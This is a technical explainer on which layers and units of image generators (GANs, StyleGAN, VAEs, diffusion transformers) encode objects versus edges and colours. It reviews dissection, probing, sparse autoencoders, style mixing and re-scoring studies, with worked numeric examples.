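# Which layers and neurons of image generators encode objects, and which encode edges and colours

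## What does it mean for a layer or a neuron to encode a feature?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, often together with a text prompt, into a picture. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Some layers may carry object-level features, which track a thing or a part of one (a bed, a door, an eye) whatever its colour or texture. Others may carry low-level features, which are local pixel patterns such as edges, textures and colours. Researchers have tried to find out which layers carry which kind of feature, and whether single neurons specialise in the same way.

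The question comes from work on image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a classifier on 1.3 million labelled photographs and projected activity in each layer back onto pixels to show which pattern in a photograph caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in many poses. They also slid a grey square across test photographs. Activity in a layer 5 map dropped sharply when the square covered the region highlighted in the projection, which is decent evidence that the projections identified what caused the activity.

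Later studies found the same order. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, a later classifier, and a dog-head detector in a deeper layer. Part of the reason may be that each neuron in an early layer of such a network receives input from only a small patch of the image, too small to contain a whole dog. This can't be the whole explanation, because the order also appears in vision transformers, whose layers can all draw on the entire image from the start. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to label neurons in four vision transformers with words. Colour words were the main category in the first layer (19 neurons in one network were labelled "green") and were almost absent from the last, where objects, animals and plants dominated.

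A generator runs the other way, from a latent code (a vector of random numbers) to pixels. If the order depends on distance from the pixels, objects should come early in a generator and edges late. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) describes convolutional generators this way, with early layers controlling global features and later layers controlling local ones. How far that is true depends on the kind of generator and on what counts as encoding.

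### Layers, units and feature maps

The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's classifier takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. It has 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 window of learned weights. The layer slides every filter over the picture and records how strongly each patch matches it. After downsampling, this leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each grid is called a feature map, and each of the 96 slots that hold them is called a channel.

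Most papers on generators use "neuron" to mean a whole channel. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls it a unit, which is clearer. A unit has one value at each location, so its feature map shows where in the picture it is active and how strongly.

Transformers also have feature maps, although their main layers have no sliding filters. A transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector of numbers for each patch. The values of one vector entry across all the patches form a feature map. In FLUX.1, a large text-to-image transformer, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 patches, so each map is a 32 by 32 grid.

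### How the four families make a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures from random codes, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed to make pictures. In the usual design, it turns the code into a small grid, and a chain of convolutional layers repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height until it reaches full size. The generator in *EigenGAN* (He, Kan and Shan, 2021) starts with a 4 by 4 grid and doubles it six times to reach 256 by 256 pixels. StyleGAN2, which much of the later research studies, starts from a fixed learned grid instead, and the code enters at every block as a "style" signal that scales the channels. Both designs produce the picture in a single pass through the network.

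A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a picture into a small code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so the decoder alone can generate a new picture in one pass from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Today most VAEs are components of larger systems. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, according to *Generative Models* (2026), the code has four channels on a grid with one eighth of the picture's height and width. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

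Diffusion models start from a grid of pure noise and clean it up over a series of passes, the denoising steps. Training runs the process backwards. It takes a real picture x₀, or its VAE code, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the picture remains at step t. The network receives xₜ and the noise level and predicts the noise ε. The training loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true noise (*Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation*, 2023). For years the standard network for this was the U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid, its second half enlarges it, and skip connections carry feature maps from the first half to layers of the same size in the second. A U-Net that works directly on pixels takes a noisy picture of height H and width W, with three colour values per pixel,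 and outputs predicted noise of the same dimensions (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

The diffusion transformer keeps the denoising procedure but replaces the U-Net with a transformer. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced it and showed that diffusion models do not need the U-Net's shape. The transformer cuts the noisy VAE code into patches, passes the patch vectors through a long stack of similar blocks, and reassembles the result. In every block, attention lets each patch use information from all the others, and the grid of patches stays the same size throughout. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reported that transformers had replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, of which the first 19 process text and image with separate weights and the remaining 38 process them together.

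### Early, late, deep and shallow

In a GAN generator or a VAE decoder, early layers are near the latent code and late layers are near the pixels. A diffusion model takes in a noisy image and produces an image-sized output, so its first and last layers are both close to the pixels. Edges could therefore be encoded in the first layers, as in a classifier, in the last layers, as in a GAN generator, or in both, with objects somewhere in the middle.

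Two further complications apply only to diffusion models. First, every denoising step runs the whole network, so locating a feature means specifying the step as well as the layer. Second, when the model works on a VAE code, the last layer of the diffusion network outputs a code rather than an image. The VAE's decoder then turns the finished code into pixels, and some of the fine texture may come from the decoder.

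Papers use the words "deep" and "shallow" in opposite ways. He, Kan and Shan number their generator's layers from the code outwards and call the lowest numbers the deepest. Pose and gender therefore belong to "deep" layers, which compute first, and hue to the "shallowest", which computes last. But when the same paper describes classifiers, the deeper layers are the ones nearest the output, so it seems to use "deep" for layers with more abstract content. Most other writing counts in the order of computation. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "deeper" for the later layers of a classifier. Two papers that both say "deep layers hold objects" may therefore be describing opposite ends of the network. "Early" and "late", counted in the order of computation, avoid this ambiguity.

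### Four senses of "encode"

The claim that a layer of a bedroom-image generator encodes beds could mean that information about beds is present in the layer, that a probe can read that information there, that a single unit corresponds to beds, or that changing the layer or unit changes the beds in the picture. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Mere presence is nearly worthless as a criterion, for a reason that Bau and colleagues give at the outset. Split the generator at any layer. The part before it computes activations r from the code z, and the part after it computes the picture x from r:

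r = h(z),  x = f(r)

The second part of the generator builds the whole picture from r, so r must contain enough information to determine whether the picture has a bed in it and where every edge is. This is true even at the first layer, so layers can't be distinguished by whether they contain information about beds or edges. The difference, they conclude, can only be in how each layer holds that information.

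The argument assumes that information can reach a later layer only by passing through every layer before it. StyleGAN2 feeds the style signal into every block, and a U-Net's skip connections bypass the middle of the network, so a single layer in either may lack information that arrives elsewhere. This weakens the claim that every layer holds everything, but it doesn't make finding a feature in a layer any more informative.

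A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property of the image from a layer's activations. For example, it might use the activations at each location to predict whether a bed is there. Its success depends partly on how powerful the probe is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the information that the activations and the concept share. Its success therefore shows only that the information is present. A simple probe, such as a weighted sum, is more informative because it can succeed only where the layer holds the property in an accessible form.

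Even then, a probe can score well on a concept that the representation does not contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with synthetic text in which probes were trained on such representations. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe scored about 50 per cent, as it should. The score rose with the correlation, because the probe was using the correlated feature instead. A probe for beds could similarly be detecting the layout of bedrooms. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises the separate problem that a network may not use information that a probe can extract. *Open Problems* therefore treats probe results as hypotheses to confirm with interventions.

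Matching tests whether a single unit's activity lines up with an object. Researchers enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the picture, keep the locations where activation exceeds a threshold, and compare them with a mask of the object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel masks that share 50 pixels cover 150 in total, so their IoU is 0.33. A good match is more specific evidence than a successful probe, which may combine information from hundreds of units. But a match is still a correlation, and researchers can only find matches for concepts on their list.

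The causal sense requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers force units to zero and see what disappears from the picture. In insertion, they force units to a high value and see what appears. Zeroing an entire layer would remove the bed along with everything else, so the test is informative only if the rest of the picture stays mostly unchanged. Bau and colleagues found this in GANs, where ablating a set of units removed trees but left the buildings in place.

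This causal sense is the one that matters for editing images. However, Barez and colleagues caution that finding one structure that controls a concept does not show that it is the only one, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. Their definition of a feature combines two of the senses, requiring that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect it.

### When one unit answers to several things

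Many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Image generators have them too. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) searched for inputs that would excite a single channel in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as much as possible, and got a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. A common explanation, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adopts as its working hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and so represent each feature as a direction across many neurons.

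Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 64,000 directions on one layer of FLUX.1, with 64 active at a time. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately, and predicts the MLP's output. This makes it possible to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in a later one, as *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does for FLUX.1. The directions found by either method are called sparse features.

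Sparse features are often much cleaner than raw units. In the same Stable Diffusion layer, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found one sparse feature for human figures and another for diagonal composition, whose example images shared no object or texture. Still, the case against single neurons is less settled than it looked a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that features that closely copy a single neuron account for about half or more of the activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs. These results may not carry over to image generators, but some neurons in FLUX.1 also earned very high interpretability scores, although sparse features did better overall.

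Whether a layer appears to encode objects or low-level features may also depend on the tool used to study it. Shabalin and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoders with a second dictionary method, which builds its directions from stored examples of activations. The two methods had similar interpretability scores, but when the researchers inspected the features, those from the autoencoders mostly represented concrete objects such as hats and faces, while those from the other method mostly represented colours, textures and regions.

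## Which layers of a GAN match objects, and which match edges and colours?

In a GAN's generator, units that match objects are rare in the first layer and most common in the middle layers. Towards the output, they give way to units that match materials and colours. The evidence mostly suggests that a generator resembles a classifier run backwards in its last layer, where edges would appear, but not in its first, where objects would appear. Most of the unit-by-unit evidence comes from one procedure, which Bau and colleagues called dissection.

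### The dissection procedure

Bau and colleagues dissected progressive GANs, a design whose training starts with very small pictures and works up to large ones. For a single unit, the steps are:

1. Generate pictures from random latent codes and save the unit's feature map for each. The scores below come from samples of 1,000 pictures.
2. Run a segmenter on the finished pictures. This is a separate network, trained on labelled photographs, that marks which pixels belong to a sofa, a table and so on.
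3. Enlarge and threshold the unit's feature map to get the unit's mask, and compute its IoU with the segmenter's mask for one class, say sofas.
4. Repeat for every class on the segmenter's list, and label the unit with the class that scores highest.

In symbols, the score of unit u for class c is

IoU(u, c) = E |(r↑ᵤ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E |(r↑ᵤ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

where r↑ᵤ is the enlarged feature map, t is the threshold and s_c(x) is the segmenter's mask for class c in picture x. The sign ∧ keeps pixels that are in both masks and ∨ keeps pixels that are in either. The bars count pixels, and E averages over the random codes.

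Each pair of unit and class has its own threshold t, the value that maximises the ratio I/H. I is the mutual information between the two masks (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and H is their joint entropy (the total uncertainty about both). The researchers chose t on a separate set of pictures, so they could not tune it to the pictures used for scoring.

Here is an invented example with one unit, the class "sofa" and three pictures of 10,000 pixels each:

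| Invented picture | Sofa pixels | Pixels in the unit's mask | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 3 (no sofa) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

The IoU is 1,200 / 4,000 = 0.30. Because the formula adds up the pixels before dividing, the third picture counts against the unit even though it has no sofa. Now suppose that a lower threshold enlarges the unit's mask to 6,000 pixels, of which 1,800 fall on sofas. The ratio I/H drops from about 0.10 to 0.06, so the procedure would prefer the higher threshold. (The IoU would drop too, to 0.25.)

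### Unit counts in living rooms and kitchens

The main comparison of layers uses a progressive GAN with 14 internal convolutional layers, trained on photographs of living rooms. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, except two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and layers 4 to 6 matched the greatest variety of objects. Bau and colleagues describe the units from layer 10 onward as matching materials, edges and colours.

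Some units in the middle layers match objects quite well. Of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 matched sofas, one of them with an IoU of 0.29. In layer 3 of a generator trained on dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not just matching a particular pattern of pixels.

The number of matching units also depends on how the GAN was trained. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the progressive GAN at layer 4. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures increased the variety of matched objects, parts and materials by more than 40 per cent. Also normalising the activations at each location added 19 per cent more matching units. The counts from one generator may therefore not be typical of other GANs.

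A follow-up gave exact counts for one layer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a progressive GAN trained on kitchens. They counted 15 layers, including the last one, which outputs the red, green and blue values of the picture. The variety of matched objects and parts peaked at layer 5, which had:

- 19 units that matched whole objects
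- 41 that matched parts of objects
- one that matched a material
- six that matched colours

In total, 67 units matched something on the list, or about 13 per cent of the layer if it has 512 units, as the description of the network implies.

"Part" has a loose meaning here. The researchers counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object class as separate parts, and these halves make up most of the 1,452 parts on their list. A unit that responds to the top half of an oven would count as a part unit. Half an oven is still much closer to an object than to an edge, so layer 5 clearly has more object-level units (60) than units for materials and colours (seven).

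The same study dissected a classifier, VGG-16, with the same segmenter and thresholds, and found the most object classes in the last convolutional layer. If the kitchen generator mirrored that classifier, it would have the most object classes in layer 1, but it has the most in layer 5.

A unit that matches an object well may not be the only one in its layer that encodes that object. In the kitchen generator, a unit for parts of windows predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while that unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them too.

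### Reading a whole layer at once

Researchers can train a probe on all the units of a layer together. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the simplest kind, a weighted sum. For each pixel, they collected the activations at that location from every layer except the last. They then trained one set of weights per class to predict whether the pixel belonged to hair, nose, bed and so on. They trained the weights on 51,200 generated pictures labelled by an ordinary segmenter and tested them on 10,000 more.

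On StyleGAN2, the weighted sum reached a mean IoU of 79.7 per cent for faces, 53.9 for bedrooms and 37.7 for churches. The better of two nonlinear networks that read the same activations reached 81.0, 55.8 and 38.7. This is decent evidence that the generator encodes object classes in a form that a weighted sum can read, because a much more powerful network gains only one or two points.

These scores pool all the layers. To compare layers, Xu and Zheng changed the training so that each layer also had to produce a segmentation of its own. They report that the richest layers are often near the middle, and that the layout becomes more refined from input to output. However, they show this in pictures and give no score for each layer. They also trained all the layers jointly, because training a separate probe for each would have cost too much. I would therefore treat this as

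 weaker evidence than a score for each layer would be.

Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, do give scores, although for groups of layers. They took activations from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces and used them to train a small convolutional network to divide a face into regions such as eyes, nose and hair. The network saw only one labelled face. They then repeated this with different groups of layers:

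| Layers used, by grid size | IoU (%), weighted by the size of each region |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 pixels | 59.6 |
| 16 to 32 pixels | 79.1 |
| 64 to 512 pixels | 69.0 |
| 4 to 32 pixels | 75.2 |
| 16 to 512 pixels | 75.0 |
| All | 77.9 |

The middle group did best and the coarsest group did worst. The middle group's lead over all the layers together is too small to be reliable, given that there was only one training face. The middle group also beat the finest layers by ten points, which is more interesting because the finest layers have the sharpest maps, and these should help them trace the outline of an eye.

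Tritrong and colleagues also drew random, meaningless shapes on a face, and their method found the same regions on other faces. A layer that scores well on eyes may therefore be tracking position on the face in general rather than eyes in particular. The same paper reports the one-face test on a VAE's decoder, which scored 51.6 per cent against the GAN's 77.9, but does not break down the VAE's score by layer.

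Clustering gives similar results without training on labels. *Editing in Style* (2020) grouped the activation vectors at each location of a layer by similarity. At StyleGAN's 32 by 32 layer, the groups matched things like eyes in faces and pillows in bedrooms. *Segmentation in Style* (2021) used much the same method on StyleGAN2 and found that later layers gave finer but less meaningful groups than earlier layers. *Editing in Style* chose its layer by looking at which groups seemed most meaningful, so its result is weaker evidence than a score.

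### How much a match is worth

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 0.75. The IoU threshold is low, since two masks of 1,000 pixels each pass it if they share just 96 pixels.

A unit can pass as a match for a large object by chance. Suppose that sofas cover 10 per cent of all pixels and that a unit's mask covers a random 10 per cent. The two masks would share 1 per cent of the pixels and cover 19 per cent in total, for an IoU of 0.053. If pixel accuracy means the share of pixels on which the masks agree, it would be 0.82, because most pixels are outside both masks. The random unit would pass both tests. For a class that covers 1 per cent of the pixels, a random mask of the same size as the class would have an IoU of only about 0.005, so a pass would be much more informative.

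Later work supports IoU, but not accuracy, as a measure of how well a label fits a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added enough false ones to double their number, and checked whether each measure's score fell as it should. IoU passed both checks and accuracy failed both. They ran these tests on classifiers and language models, so the result may not fully apply to generators.

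The bar also seems to work better in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word. Dissection had labelled 154 of those units, and for 149 of them, most raters judged the label accurate. But the other 311 units had no consistent description, even though layer 4 is one of the layers richest in objects.

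#### The list of concepts

One unit in layer 4 was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. People easily noticed this pattern, but the segmenter had no label for the bars, so dissection found no confident match for the unit. Dissection may therefore undercount units for simple shapes in the middle layers.

The claim that late layers match edges is plausible, but it has less evidence than the claim about objects. The list in the 2018 study had 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials, plus the halves of objects, and the 2020 list added 11 colours. Neither list's description mentions a class for edges, so the claim probably comes from looking at the pictures that activate each unit. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the 2018 work, describes the same late layers as matching "materials and shapes" and doesn't mention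 edges or colours.

The segmenter also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its mean IoU was 23.4 per cent on objects and 54.2 per cent on materials. It does worse on unrealistic pictures. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, its errors led dissection to find units for sky, ground and buildings. For classifiers, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed list of concepts with open-vocabulary segmenters, which would help with missing concepts but not with segmentation errors.

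#### The threshold

The kitchen study used a different threshold from the living-room study, so their scores aren't comparable. The kitchen study kept the top 1 per cent of each unit's activations and required an IoU of 4 per cent. This ruled out very large regions, because a mask that covers 1 per cent of the pixels can't reach 4 per cent on a class that covers more than a quarter of them, even if the mask lies entirely within the class.

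The choice of threshold may also affect how many units are labelled as objects and how many as colours. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) varied the threshold for units in classifiers and found that lower thresholds produced more colour labels and higher ones more object labels. The paper attributes this to neurons responding to different concepts at different levels of activation. If generators behave the same way, the count of six colour units in layer 5 of the kitchen generator could be too low. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation, which needs no threshold, identified the right label more reliably than IoU did.

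#### The size of the grid

In the kitchen generator, layer 4 has an 8 by 8 grid and the picture is 256 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A vertical line one pixel wide running the full height of the picture has 256 pixels. A mask one cell wide along that line has 8,192 pixels, so the IoU between the line and the mask is 0.03. A high threshold can narrow the mask a little after enlargement, but a grid this coarse can't trace thin edges. Dissection would therefore find no edge units in the early layers even if those layers carried information about edges.

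A coarse grid could also hide matches to objects in the first layer, where the grid is only 4 by 4. Ceilings are among the few things such a grid can match, because they are large and always at the top, and the two exceptional units tended to match ceilings. But the grid doesn't need to be very fine, since 8 by 8 was enough for the 65 sofa units in layer 4.

None of this explains why object units become rare near the output, even though the grids there are fine enough to match almost anything. The number of object units falls partly because the layers get smaller, from 512 units in the early layers to 32 in the 14th. But layer size can't explain the change in what the remaining units match, or the lower scores that Tritrong and colleagues got from the finest layers.

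### The middle peak and the first layer

Object-level features are easiest to find in the middle layers of a GAN, whether by dissection, whole-layer probes or clustering. There is good evidence that layers near the output encode materials and colours, but weaker evidence that they encode edges.

The first layer can still affect objects. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) disabled combinations of units in a small six-layer face generator and found that first-layer units contributed to facial features, while later ones contributed to edges and textures. A first-layer unit can affect which face appears even if its feature map doesn't line up with any part of the face. Matching can't detect this influence because it only compares locations.

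## What changes in the image when the input to one layer changes?

StyleGAN receives the latent code at every layer, so researchers can change the code at only a few layers and compare the pictures before and after. In these tests, early layers mostly control pose and layout, the next layers control objects or parts of the face, and late layers control colours and fine texture. This order is largely consistent across different kinds of training pictures, but the exact layer for each attribute varies more. For example, researchers have found that lighting can be controlled by early, middle or late layers.

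### How a code reaches every layer

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced the original StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A small separate network turns the random code z, a vector of 512 numbers, into another vector of the same length, w. Each of the generator's 18 layers computes its own "style" from w. The generator has two layers for each grid size, from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024.

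A style consists of two numbers for each unit in the layer, a scale s and a shift b. The layer applies them to the unit's feature map x after each convolution:

AdaIN(xᵢ, y) = sᵢ · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + bᵢ

Here y is the style, i is the unit, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's feature map. Suppose a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes these to 0 and 1. A scale of 3 and a shift of 2 then give the map a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. A map that started with a mean of 100 would end up with the same mean and standard deviation.

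This is why Karras and colleagues expected each style to have a limited effect. A style sets the strength of each feature map for the next convolution, and the next style then overrides those strengths. However, the normalisation erases only a map's overall strength and keeps its spatial pattern. If an early style helps to place a head on the left, that position is still present in the input to later layers.

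The separation between layers depends partly on this normalisation. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, reports that a style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more. Unless something counteracts this, later layers can't process the activations properly when the codes are mixed. Removing the normalisation would have eliminated blob-like flaws in the pictures and slightly improved the quality scores, but control over separate scales would have been lost. StyleGAN2 instead divides each convolution's weights by the amplification expected from the style.

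### Mixing the styles of two faces

Style mixing takes the codes of two faces, A and B, and generates a third picture with B's styles at some layers and A's styles at the rest. Karras and colleagues divided the layers of the original StyleGAN into three groups by grid size:

| Group | Grid sizes | Layers | What the picture took from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 to 8 pixels | 4 | Pose, general hair style, face shape, glasses |
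| Middle | 16 to 32 pixels | 4 | Smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed |
| Fine | 64 to 1,024 pixels | 10 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

When B supplied only the coarse styles, all the colours, including those of the lighting, still came from A. When B supplied only the middle styles, the pose, general face shape and glasses stayed as they were in A. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed only one group of styles at a time. But it consists of example pictures, with no count of how often each attribute changed with its group.

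Training also encouraged the layers to work independently. In their final version, Karras and colleagues used two codes for up to 90 per cent of the training pictures, switching from one to the other at a random layer, a method they call mixing regularisation. They measured its effect with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators. With one code per picture, the FID was about 4.4 with or without mixing in training. With two codes per picture, it rose to 8.2 for the generator trained without mixing, but only to 5.1 for the one trained with it.

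The order of the layers might therefore be a product of mixing regularisation. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced *StyleGAN3*, tested this by switching the regularisation off. Obviously broken pictures remained rare. Head pose, rough face shape, hair length and glasses still seemed to follow layers 0 to 6, while colouring and finer facial features mostly followed layers 7 to 14. Control was somewhat worse, though, and masculine or feminine features did not reliably come from either face. Moving the boundary between the two groups of layers fixed that problem, but similar ones remained. Judging by these hand-picked examples, mixing regularisation sharpens the separation but doesn't create it.

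A layer's effect also depends on which of its inputs changes. Besides the style, every StyleGAN layer receives a grid of random noise. Karras and colleagues generated the same face with 100 different sets of noise, and its pose and identity stayed the same. Noise in the layers up to 32 pixels produced large curls of hair and larger background features, while noise in the layers from 64 pixels produced finer curls and skin pores. The 4-pixel layers can therefore change the pose through their styles but not through their noise. For both inputs, lower-resolution layers affect larger features.

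Later work has found exceptions to this division between layers, but *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, still describes StyleGAN's early layers as setting pose and shape and its later layers as setting colour and fine details. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) used style mixing to transfer expressions from one macaque to another.

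*FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) describes a system that hides people's identities by mixing the codes for their faces with random ones. It assigns pose and face shape to layers 0 to 2, identity to layers 3 to 7, and details such as hair style and background to layers 8 to 17. Simple mixing did not separate identity cleanly from other features, so the system adjusts the mixed code further. The original account differs on hair style, which it places in the first eight layers.

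The separation between shape and appearance is also imperfect in EG3D, a generator similar to StyleGAN that builds pictures with a 3D structure. An earlier method used EG3D's first seven style layers for shape and its last seven for appearance. *3D-aware Image Generation and Editing with Multi-modal Conditions* (2024) reports that the first seven also determine some of the coarse appearance, and that the last several can only refine the texture.

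The order also separates coarse shape from fine shape, not just shape from colour. *StyleFields* (2026) applies a similar layered design to 3D shapes alone. Swapping the later codes usually preserved a shape's silhouette and proportions and changed its finer geometry.

### Layout, objects and colours in rooms

Style mixing shows what moves from one picture to another, but someone has to look at the pictures and describe the difference. *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (Yang, Shen and Zhou, 2019) instead uses existing image classifiers to measure each layer's effect on four kinds of variation: a room's layout, the objects that distinguish one type of room from another, attributes such as indoor lighting, and the colour scheme.

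Their main test used a StyleGAN trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, with 500,000 pictures of each. For each concept, the procedure was:

1. Generate 500,000 pictures from random codes and have a classifier score each one for the concept. One classifier recognised 365 types of scene and another 102 attributes, while a third tool estimated the room's layout. The colour scheme came from a histogram of hues.
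2. Take the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest.
3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the codes of these two groups, using a linear support vector machine (SVM).
4. Generate 1,000 new pictures, move their codes a fixed distance at right angles to the boundary, towards the high-scoring side, and score the resulting pictures again.

Yang and colleagues call the last step re-scoring. Its result for concept i is

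Δsᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ max( Fᵢ(G(zᵏ + λnᵢ)) − Fᵢ(G(zᵏ)), 0 )

where G is the generator, Fᵢ is the classifier's score, zᵏ is the k-th of K = 1,000 codes, and nᵢ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, with length 1. The step size λ is 2. To test one layer, the researchers replaced z in the formula with that layer's style.

For example, suppose a push changes the "indoor lighting" scores of three pictures from 0.3 to 0.7, from 0.5 to 0.6, and from 0.6 to 0.4. The formula replaces any drop with zero, so the gains are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Their average, Δs, is about 0.17.

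Because Δs ignores drops in the score, it can be positive even when the average score doesn't change. If a push raised the score by 0.2 in half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, Δs would be 0.1. A layer that merely disrupts the picture could therefore get a positive Δs for many concepts, so comparing Δs between layers is more informative than checking whether a single layer's Δs is above zero.

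#### The four groups of layers

The generator had 14 layers and made images of 256 by 256 pixels. Layout changed most with the input to layers 0 and 1, objects with the input to layers 2 to 5, attributes with the input to layers 6 to 11, and the colour scheme with the input to layers 12 and 13. Yang and colleagues call these groups of layers bottom, lower, upper and top, in the order the generator computes them.

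There are two layers per grid size. The 4-pixel layers control layout, the 8- and 16-pixel layers control objects, the 32- to 128-pixel layers control attributes, and the 256-pixel layers control colour. The face study instead groups the 8-pixel layers with pose.

The researchers also checked the result with people. They generated 500 pictures, changed them at each group of layers, and asked 20 people to choose the most appropriate group for each concept:

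| Concept | Bottom (0–1) | Lower (2–5) | Upper (6–11) | Top (12–13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

(The attributes row adds up to only 95 per cent in the paper.) Checking the results with people matters because re-scoring uses the same classifier to find a boundary and to judge the result, so a classifier that confused lighting with wood, for example, would repeat its mistake in both steps. The people's choices largely agree with the classifiers, although the distinction between attributes and colours is less clear than the others.

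To test the effect on objects, the researchers moved the code from one type of room towards another, rather than moving individual objects. They used a segmenter to see what changed in 500 living rooms. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and when the code moved from bedroom towards dining room, beds turned into tables and chairs. Most of the ceilings and floors remained, and in one example a lamp stayed in the same place. This suggests that the lower layers can change which objects fill a layout that earlier layers have already set. It also fits reasonably well with dissection of a different GAN, which found that the units matching objects were most numerous a few layers in.

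#### Two controls

When the researchers changed the bottom layers, only the layout changed, whichever direction they used. They tried four directions, one each for layout, type of room, indoor lighting and colour scheme, to test whether layout appeared to belong to these layers only because they had used a direction chosen for layout. Pushing the bottom layers from bedroom towards living room, for instance, just moved the viewpoint. The changes these layers can make seem to depend much more on the layers themselves than on the direction of the push.

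Adjusting every layer to increase indoor lighting also changed the objects in the room, while adjusting only the upper layers changed the lighting without changing the objects. Both results come from example pictures, so they don't show how often adjusting the upper layers changes the objects too.

The second control showed that re-scoring was needed, because an accurate boundary is not enough to show that the generator can vary a concept. In a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms, almost every attribute had an accurate boundary. Even the least accurate, for "railroad", separated the high-scoring and low-scoring codes with 72.3 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50.

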